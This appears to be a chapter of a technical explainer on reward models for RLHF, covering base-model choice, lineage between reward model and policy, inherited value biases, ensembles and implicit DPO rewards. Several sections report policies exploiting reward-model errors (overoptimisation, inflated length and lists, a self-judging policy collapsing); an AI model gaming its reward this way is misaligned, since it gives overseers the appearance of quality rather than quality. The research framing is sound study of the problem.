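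The table shows their best result for each starting model of 7 or 8 billion parameters after training on both datasets. The last column gives the RewardBench scores from *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, which used regression on a much smaller set of ratings. Tulu 3 is a series of checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, first with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose outputs can be checked automatically. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is Meta's own chat model from the same pretrained weights.

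| Starting model | RewardBench 2 average | Factuality | Mathematics | Safety | RewardBench, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | 68.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 68.7 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 68.7 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 83.2 |
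| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 83.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |

In both studies, the pretrained Llama model was the worst starting point. Supervised fine-tuning alone added 3.3 points in one study and 11.3 in the other. The larger gain came with the smaller dataset, which makes sense if post-training teaches the model some of what it would otherwise have to learn from preference data.

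The two studies had different results for the later stages. In the regression study, DPO and reinforcement learning each made Tulu a worse starting point, and Tulu after SFT beat Llama Instruct by a point. On RewardBench 2, the later Tulu stages were slightly better than SFT, and Llama Instruct beat every Tulu checkpoint by at least 4 points. The studies used different data, losses and tests, so either pattern could be specific to its setting. A developer can safely prefer a post-trained model to a pretrained one, but has to test which post-trained checkpoint works best.

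Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model keeps skills that its starting model gained in post-training. In their main example, reward models started from Tulu's later stages were better in most domains than those started from its SFT stage, but worse on safety, and the Tulu models themselves changed in the same way. Some of these differences are small given the number of prompts. With 183 mathematics prompts, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 3.6 points, so the rise from 57.9 to 62.8 after DPO could easily be noise. The scores are also the best of several runs, which adds more uncertainty.

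The result for Qwen in mathematics is clearer. Its reward model scored 71.6%, against 61.7% for Llama Instruct and 69.9% for a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama Instruct. Much of this advantage existed before post-training, since the pretrained Qwen model already scored 68.3%. The advantage also depended on the preference data, as Qwen led by only 0.6 points when both 7- and 8-billion-parameter reward models were trained on the Tulu dataset alone. In Skywork's second series of reward models, Qwen had no lead in mathematics. The Llama 3.1 8B version scored 77.6%, and the version built on the newer Qwen3 8B scored 77.0%.

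### Best-of-N and PPO give opposite rankings

A reward model's RewardBench 2 score is a good guide to how well it performs in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. They then used 113 reward models to pick one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got most of their 16 responses right, which left the reward models little to choose between.

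They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks. The version of Tulu trained with DPO on the same Tulu preference data scored 60.3. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the policy.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu start, Tulu prompts included in training | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
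| The same, with preference labels deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu start, Skywork prompts only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct start | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, all nine policies scored within 1.2 points of one another, although their reward models' benchmark scores spanned almost 19 points. Below that range, low benchmark scores did predict poor results, and the worst reward model lowered the policy's score by 16 points.

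The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and made the best picks in best-of-16. But they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the first group improved it by about 6. The best of the three did no better than a Tulu reward model with flipped labels. These three also scored highest on the original RewardBench, so the gap between benchmark score and policy improvement is not specific to RewardBench 2.

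### Does the reward model have to share the policy's lineage?

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, because performance can otherwise drop significantly. Meta had earlier followed a similar rule for Llama 2, starting the reward models from its chat models so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model that lacks a relevant fact can't distinguish a correct answer from a confident but made-up one, and may reward the made-up answer.

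The PPO experiment tests only a mismatch in post-training. Llama Instruct and Tulu don't share a lineage, meaning that neither descends from the other through a chain of checkpoints, but they have the same pretrained parent, architecture and tokeniser. Malik and colleagues left out reward models with other tokenisers because mixing tokenisers complicates PPO, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a reward model from another family.

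It also has only one mismatched starting model and one policy. Llama Instruct reward models may be a poor match for a Tulu policy, or they may train any policy poorly. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would separate these explanations by showing whether the ranking reverses.

InstructGPT is an early counterexample to a strict rule that the reward model must match the policy. Its reward model and its 6-billion-parameter policy were both fine-tuned from GPT-3, but neither descended from the other, as with Llama Instruct and Tulu. Ouyang and colleagues also used that reward model to train policies of 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters, which came from separate pretraining runs. They reported "similar results" with a reward model that started from the SFT model and so did share a lineage with the policy, but they gave no figures and might not have noticed a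 gap of a few points.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) report a much larger set of results in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four small policies, two from Llama and one each from OLMo and Qwen3, against each of 13 reward models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and InternLM families, and ran every combination three times. They trained with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt. For the gold reward, they used ArmoRM, a separate reward model not used in training.

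Shang and colleagues studied which reward errors harm a policy. They did not set out to test lineage, but they tried enough combinations that their results can be used to check whether it matters. If matching mattered, Llama reward models should do best with the Llama policies and Qwen reward models with the Qwen policy. The table shows the rise in gold reward for six of the 13. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

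| Reward model | Llama 3.2 3B policy | Llama 3.2 1B policy | OLMo 2 1B policy | Qwen3 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.390 | 0.234 | 2.213 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 1.7B | 0.272 | 0.390 | 0.241 | 2.203 |
| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.238 | 0.362 | 0.213 | 2.179 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 8B | 0.281 | 0.389 | 0.226 | 2.214 |
| GRM, from Llama 3.2 3B | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 | 2.257 |
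| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |

The four Skywork reward models make the fairest comparison because they belong to the same developer's series. With the Llama 1B policy, the reward models built on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B tied. At 8 billion parameters, the Qwen reward model did better than the Llama one with both Llama policies, even though the Llama one shared their family. With the Qwen policy, the reward model built on Qwen3 1.7B itself came sixth of 13, and a Llama reward model came first.

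That reward model, GRM, also came first with both Llama policies. Because it led with Qwen too, its large lead with the Llama 3B policy isn't good evidence that shared lineage helps. With OLMo, GRM came eleventh, and the InternLM reward model came first despite making two of the other policies much worse. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, but model family doesn't predict which one it will be.

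The 13 also include a reward model that Malik and colleagues released, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on both of their datasets, the same combination that did so badly with Tulu. It tied for tenth place when used to train the Llama 3B policy, and came twelfth with Llama 1B, eleventh with Qwen and last with OLMo. Meta had post-trained both Llama policies and the model this reward model was built on, but not Tulu, and the reward model still trained the Llama policies poorly. This favours the explanation that it trains policies poorly in general.

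The evidence isn't decisive, because neither Llama policy strictly shares a lineage with the reward model. The gold reward also comes from another model, ArmoRM, whereas Malik and colleagues used benchmark results. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3, which might help reward models that resemble it. That would make a Llama advantage easier to find, but none appeared consistently.

### Training across families in practice

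Some developers train a policy against a reward model from another model family, and the policy can still improve. Chang and colleagues trained a policy built on GLM-4.5-Air, Zhipu's 106-billion-parameter model, against a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3. Their RLHF stage brought gains, especially in creative writing. They did not try a reward model from the policy's own family, which might have done better still.

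Some evidence favors choosing a model unrelated to the policy. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) uses no preference data. Instead, the reward for each response depends on the probability that a second language model, the verifier, assigns to it. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model served as its own verifier, the trained policy beat the original in 63.0% of comparisons. With a Gemma 4 model as verifier, it won 70.0%. The paper argues that a verifier from the same family can only strengthen what is already likely under the policy, while an unrelated one supplies independent information.

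That comparison also changes the verifier's size, and the larger Gemma model may simply be a better judge. A reward model trained on preference pairs also learns from labels, which this verifier lacks. Starting the reward model from a different checkpoint than the policy could still plausibly help, because models from the same checkpoint are likely to share some errors, and the reward model won't penalise the errors it shares.

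### What might explain the drop

Nobody has established why the Llama Instruct reward models failed with Tulu. In the best-of-16 results, they picked better responses from the untrained policy than the matched reward models did, so they could judge Tulu's writing. If their judgment failed, it must have been on responses the policy produced later, after training had changed it.

The scale of the scores might also explain the gap, since a narrower spread acts like a larger β and limits how far the policy moves. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05 and confirmed that the gap remained when they lowered β to 0.0325, which is equivalent to multiplying the scores by about 1.5. Reward models built from different starting models can differ by more than this in score spread, so a stronger test would adjust β to each reward model's spread. Differences in reward variance within a prompt could have a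 similar effect.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models score text from their own starting model somewhat higher than other reward models do. A reward model started from Llama Instruct may therefore push Tulu towards Meta's style, which would not necessarily improve Tulu's benchmark scores.

If the trouble comes from changes in the policy during training, matching the starting models can help only temporarily. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes giving the reward model the policy's current hidden states, which a small added network combines with the reward model's own. This works even when the two models have different architectures. The paper proves that the method lowers an upper bound on the reward model's error, provided that the policy's hidden states carry useful information about the reward. Lowering that bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error,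 but if the method works in practice, the choice of starting model would matter less.

### When the prompts don't match

The two Tulu reward models trained only on Skywork data shared the policy's lineage, but the policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, compared with about 60 for the first group. Malik and colleagues attribute the lower scores to PPO's use of prompts from the Tulu dataset, which these reward models had not been trained on.

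The Tulu dataset also differs from Skywork's in other ways. It is more than three times as large, and some of its responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that PPO then trained. A reward model trained on Tulu data therefore learned from some of this policy's own responses, and the experiment can't separate that advantage from familiarity with the prompts. Adding Skywork data to the Tulu data did no harm, and the best result with the combined data was 60.4. It seems important that the training data covers the policy's prompts and responses, but it can also include data from elsewhere.

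Matching the prompts didn't make the Llama Instruct reward models perform as well as the first group. The one trained only on Tulu data produced the best policy of the three, but that policy scored 56.4, nearly 4 points below the first group's average.

Prompts matter for testing a reward model as well as for training it. Shang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their 13 reward models on the prompts they used for policy training and again on RewardBench 2, using labels from ArmoRM both times. Accuracy on the policy-training prompts only weakly predicted how much each policy improved. On RewardBench 2, more accurate reward models tended to produce smaller gains.

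Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the checkpoint. Their results suggest that the resulting reward model need not score very high. The Tulu reward model trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate scored lowest of the first group on RewardBench 2, yet the policy trained with it finished slightly ahead of the policy trained with the highest-scoring one. A team that can't train its own reward model would do better to try two or three downloaded ones in short policy runs than to choose by leaderboard rank.

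## Which biases and errors does a reward model inherit from its starting model?

A reward model keeps some of its starting model's skills, and it can also keep its values and mistakes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one from Llama and one from Gemma, Google's family of open models. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama version gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love".

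### Scoring every one-word answer

This example comes from exhaustive token search, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a complete response to the prompt and ranks the tokens by score. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary, one prompt takes 128,256 forward passes. The ranking covers every one-token answer, so it doesn't depend on which answers a policy produces. In an earlier search of ten reward models, the choice of starting model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their rankings differed.

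The paper measures values from the rankings using word lists that psychologists compiled and validated. The lists cover agency words, which concern individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). In the main test, ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, scored nouns from these lists. Half of the 54 prompts were requests for the best thing in the world and half for the worst, in varied wordings.

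On the positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, as expected if the scores reflect what the words mean. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call medium. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

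Both the Gemma and Llama reward models had more communion words than agency words among their top 10 tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma. The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The paper also tested five moral categories. On the positive prompts, Llama reward models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect a tendency to score certain words higher whatever the prompt.

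The sample of ten public models is also uneven. Three of the four Gemma reward models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model has more than 8 billion, so size could explain part of the gap. The paper's other experiments deal with this problem.

### Tracing the gap to the starting models

If reward models inherit the gap, the language models they start from should show it too. The researchers gave the same prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and ranked the nouns by the probability each model assigned them. The rankings showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts. The pattern appeared in both the chat and the pretrained-only versions, so it predates any post-training.

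They then looked for the largest differences between the two chat models across all 85,517 tokens that their vocabularies share. The obvious measure is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, but tokens that neither model would ever produce can dominate it. They therefore weighted the log-ratio by the average probability:

½ (p_Llama + p_Gemma) · (log p_Llama − log p_Gemma)

A token with a probability of 0.5 under Llama and 0.1 under Gemma scores 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²⁰ has a log-ratio of 18.4, but its weighted score is almost zero. The researchers checked the measure by fine-tuning a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered those words.

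"Freedom" scored highest of all the tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). The gap mostly grew with model size, so a larger starting model is unlikely to remove it.

### How much preference data offsets it

In a controlled test, the researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference pairs with the same settings. When they used the 77,000 pairs of a Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models' word rankings was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps. The Llama model came to score words such as "families" higher than before, and the Gemma model came to score words such as "choice" higher. The rankings then stabilized but still differed.

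Further runs used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data shrank the gap. Offsetting it took about 100,000 pairs, which is more than many preference datasets contain. This figure is specific to these two starting models and these two values. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama one after training on 106,000 pairs. In the Skywork run, the gap between the Qwen and Llama models did not narrow at all.

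Two features of the set-up make 100,000 an uncertain estimate. Every run made two passes through its data, so more pairs also meant more updates, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The runs also trained low-rank adapters, which limit how far the weights can move, so full fine-tuning might remove more of the gap with the same data. However, public Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs with hidden-state regularisation still differed strikingly, perhaps because that method preserves the starting model's features.

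There is strong evidence that the leaning exists and comes from the starting model, but weaker evidence on how much it matters. In practice, reward models rarely score one-word answers. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens, which are still far shorter than ordinary responses. The controlled runs used only small models, and the researchers did not train a policy, so nobody knows how much the gap would change a finished chatbot's answers.

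Reward models may also inherit values on contested topics from their starting models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting alone doesn't correct this. The result doesn't show whether the opinions came from pretraining or the preference labels.

### Why reward models make the same mistakes

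Developers often train an ensemble of reward models and average their scores to cancel errors, but this works only for errors that differ between the models. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with identical hidden states, so they represent the same features of a text and miss the same ones. They usually also learn from the same preference pairs. When one model scores a response incorrectly, the others are therefore likely to make the same error.

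Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the arithmetic. If each of J reward models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

With five models and independent errors (ρ = 0), the variance falls to 0.20σ². With ρ at 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68σ², the same as with about 1.5 independent models. A hundred models would still leave 0.60σ². In a test on real judges, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

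Optimisation makes the remaining error more harmful, because picking the highest score favours responses that the ensemble overrates. In best-of-N sampling, if the errors don't have heavy tails, the expected overrating of the chosen response is at most √(2v · log N), where v is the variance of the averaged error. With σ = 1 and N = 16, this bound is 2.35 for a single model, 1.94 for five models with ρ = 0.6, and 1.05 for five independent models.

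Disagreement between the members of an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all share. If five reward models all give a poor poem a score of 3, their scores have no spread, just as they would if the poem were good and 3 were the correct score. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because lowering a response's true quality and raising the shared error by the same amount leaves every score unchanged. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or an automatic check.

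*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on an ensemble of n reward models approaches the best achievable gold reward at a rate of 1/√n if the reward models' errors are unbiased. Reward models built on the same base model may share mistakes, which could break this condition.

### Ensembles from one pretrained model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first test of ensembles against overoptimisation in RLHF, and its results were encouraging. The researchers trained five reward models from the same pretrained model on the same data, changing only the random initial weights of the new head and the order of the pairs. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the preference labels and the gold reward. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human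 disagreement.

They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose four members score a response between 0.9 and 1.2 and the fifth scores it 4.0:

| Rule | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2 + 4.0) / 5 | 1.64 |
| Minimum | lowest of the five | 0.90 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.64 − 0.5 × 1.40 | 0.94 |

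The mean still lets one faulty member raise the reward, while the other two rules are more conservative and mostly prevent this. With best-of-N at up to 12,500 samples and noisy labels, only the mean of the three overoptimised. All three improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation, and a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited how much the policy improved.

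Taking the minimum score across ensemble members only makes sense if they all use the same zero point for each prompt, so the centring term described earlier is useful for ensembles as well as for PPO.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the shared pretrained model was a weakness. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they were trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

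On held-out pairs for summaries and dialogue, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one point. But when choosing the best of 16 new responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining seed as the one choosing also tended to overrate its choice, while those with a different seed gave it much lower scores. Changing the seed alone changed these shared errors, which is direct evidence that pretraining produces them.

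Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds selected better responses than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. When 3-billion-parameter reward models chose among summaries, the chosen summary beat the SFT model's in 90% of cases with the pretraining-seed ensemble, 87.3% with the fine-tuning-seed ensemble, and 85.3% with an average single reward model. In PPO, the gold reward fell most often with single reward models and least often with pretraining-seed ensembles.

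But all of these ensembles failed in some of the same ways. For dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about half after PPO, for both the ensemble and three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The pretraining seed can't explain these failures, and changing it can't fix them, because the ensemble members still shared an architecture, a type of pretraining text and a fine-tuning dataset. For summaries, the preference data is a likely cause, since labellers slightly favoured longer and more extractive summaries and PPO greatly exaggerated both traits. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy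 produces outputs very unlike the training data, and that every ensemble member extrapolates to them wrongly in the same way.

Coste and colleagues probably reached a more optimistic conclusion about ensembles because their labels came from a reward model, with some flipped at random. An ensemble can partly average away the errors that random flips cause. Human labels also contain consistent biases, such as a preference for longer responses, which every member of the ensemble learns.

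### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute to run as a single model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned several reward models with different data orders, learning rates and SFT checkpoints, then averaged their weights into a single model that needs no extra compute to run. Averaging works only if all the models share the same pretraining, which keeps their weights close enough for the average to be a good model too.

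In a simplified two-layer model, weight averaging also weakens features that only some fine-tuning runs learn more than score averaging does. If a run learns to use a feature with probability p, averaging scores gives the feature a strength of p, while averaging weights gives it p², because the feature has to be present in both layers. A quirk that 20% of runs learn has a strength of 0.20 with score averaging and 0.04 with weight averaging. A feature that every run learns stays at 1 with both.

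This explains why weight averaging helps with noisy labels, which different runs memorise in different ways. When the team swapped 25% of the training labels, the averaged model memorised fewer of them than an ensemble did and was more accurate on new kinds of summary. For the same reason, weight averaging fully preserves any bias that every run inherits from the starting model. Using models with different pretraining would address those biases, but weight averaging can't combine such models.

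A policy trained with the averaged reward model still won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The language model that had labelled the training pairs also judged these comparisons, so they couldn't reveal errors in its labels. A control reward model with separate pretraining also scored the policy trained with the averaged model higher. Averaging up to ten models delayed the fall in this control reward during training but didn't prevent it.

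Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three reward heads on one shared transformer and reports less overoptimisation than with a single head. The heads all use the same hidden states, so they can't correct an error in those states. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters, which do change the hidden states, were harder to exploit than ensembles of heads.

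Combining reward models helps only modestly when they share errors. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The average of all five picked a correct answer about 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. None of the more elaborate rules clearly beat the plain average. The policy solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the gain could differ for stronger policies.

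### Length, confidence, agreement and style

Looking at specific biases makes it easier to ask what comes from the starting model and what comes from the data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured several biases in five public reward models. Three are Skywork V2 models, which share a training procedure but have different starting models. The fourth is the reward model that Malik and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the fifth is an older one built on DeBERTa, a small Microsoft model.

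| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one: concise → verbose | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with the user's wrong answer | Confidence tracks correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% | 0.00 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% | 0.07 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% | 0.18 |
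| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% → 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% | 0.35 |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% → 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% | 0.27 |

**Length.** The second column compares correct and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Making the correct solution nearly three times as long led the DeBERTa model to favor it more and all four newer models to favor it less. Fein and colleagues attribute this to datasets that developers had curated to remove the earlier bias toward length, which overcorrected. The data seems to matter more than the starting model here, since the three Skywork models lost 7.5 to 13.9 points while the other Llama model lost 25.

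**Sycophancy.** The fourth column covers questions the reward model gets right unaided. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, every model scored a response that agreed with the user above the correct one at least 24% of the time. The two Llama models differed by 27 points, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork models built on Llama and Qwen differed by 7. This again suggests the training data matters more than the starting model. Size may also help, since the rate was 43% for the smaller Qwen model and 24% for the larger.

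**Overconfidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy with every model. The four newer models lost 23 to 31 points, with no clear pattern by family or data. The last column gives the correlation between the confidence label a reward model favours for an answer (low, medium or high) and whether the model ranks the correct answer first. On this measure, both Llama models did better than both Qwen models, and the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models differed by a factor of almost two, so this bias does seem to follow the starting model.

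**Style.** To measure a reward model's preference for a particular language model's style, the team calculated how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under that language model than under nine others, and correlated the result with the reward. All five reward models most favoured the style of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, whereas an inherited preference should have made each favour its own family's style. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of 0.06 with its starting model's style and 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B's. Shared preference data is a more likely source of the preference than the starting models, although responses in the favoured style may have been better.

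These comparisons are suggestive at best, because there are only one or two models for each combination of model family and data. The two Llama reward models also differ in ways other than their preference pairs.

Some of the biases have a simple form inside the network. Fein and colleagues took the average hidden state for verbose answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from each hidden state h before the reward head w read it. For a linear head, this is the same as editing the head once:

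w · ( h − (p · h) p ) = ( w − (p · w) p ) · h

The edit raised the verbose accuracy of Malik and colleagues' model from 56.2% to 75.5% and barely changed its concise accuracy. *HARVE* (2026) edits the head directly, using several directions at once. Across eight reward models, HARVE's edit made them prefer good responses to ones with misleading surface cues 21.1 percentage points more often on the targeted categories.

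These results are consistent with the starting model supplying a feature such as length in its hidden states, and the preference data largely determining how much weight the head gives it. The same method failed for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. It also failed for style.

### Is a policy from the same family more likely to exploit the errors?

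A policy can only learn to exploit a reward model's error if it sometimes produces the text that triggers the error, and a policy with the same biases as the reward model may produce such text more often. Biases shared by the two models also compound. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy's odds between two responses are the SFT model's odds multiplied by exp(score gap / β). Suppose a reward model scores "Freedom" 0.05 above "Love" and β is 0.05. The odds of "Freedom" over "Love" then rise by a factor of 2.7. A policy that started at three to one for "Freedom" would end at about eight to one, while a policy that started at three to one for "Love" would end close to even.

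There is little evidence for a general effect. Malik and colleagues found that reward models score text from their own starting model slightly higher, but the style measurements above don't show this preference consistently. Shang and colleagues found no consistent advantage or disadvantage for reward models from the policy's own family, though their experiments could have missed a small effect.

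*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an extreme case in which a Qwen policy judged its own answers. The policy learned to exploit its own judgment, and training collapsed. Adding frozen judges from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the late collapse, so mixing model families isn't a sufficient defence. The result is weak evidence about reward models trained on preference pairs, because the policy still supplied one of the four judgments and the reward was the average log-probability that the four models gave to the answer "Yes".

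A direct test would train reward models from two families on the same pairs, scale their scores to the same spread, and train a policy from each family against both. None of these studies did this. The test would also need a judge that doesn't share the reward models' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their PPO policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, they saw less overoptimisation than with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data.

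## Is a scalar score better than an implicit reward or a written verdict?

Nearly all the reward models described so far end in a reward head. Two other kinds keep the transformer's original output layer. An implicit reward model scores a response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under a reference model. A generative reward model takes the responses as part of its prompt and generates a written verdict on which is better, with or without reasoning first.

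### Deriving the implicit reward

The implicit reward comes from DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. They started from the formula given earlier for the best possible policy under a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

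r(x, y) = β · log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss like any other offset. What remains is a loss that needs no reward head:

L = −log σ( β · log [ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β · log [ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

This is the ordinary ranking loss on preference pairs, with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so every response has a reward of zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen goldfish poem from −60 to −55 and lowers that of the rejected poem from −58 to −61. Their rewards are then 0.5 and −0.3, which gives a gap of 0.8 and a loss of 0.371. A reward head that scored the poems 1.2 and 0.4 would have the same gap and the same loss.

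Most developers use DPO to get a policy and ignore the implicit reward. But the trained model and its reference can also be used to score responses from other models, so together they can serve as a reward model without further training.

### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

*RewardBench*, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) and other tests had already shown that implicit reward models rank responses less accurately than models with a reward head. To find the cause, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six chat models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with the same loss and pairs. One set of runs used UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and the other used RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. The table gives average RM accuracy in per cent.

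| Training data | Test | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

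The implicit models performed poorly when the meaning stayed similar but the wording changed. After training on RewardMATH, they were near chance on another set of mathematics solutions, while the models with a reward head made almost no mistakes on it.

The explanation lies in how one training step changes the score of a response the model has not seen. If only the reward head is trained, the change is proportional to

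h_new · (h_c − h_r)

so the new response gains if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. The words themselves don't matter except through the hidden state, and hidden states tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

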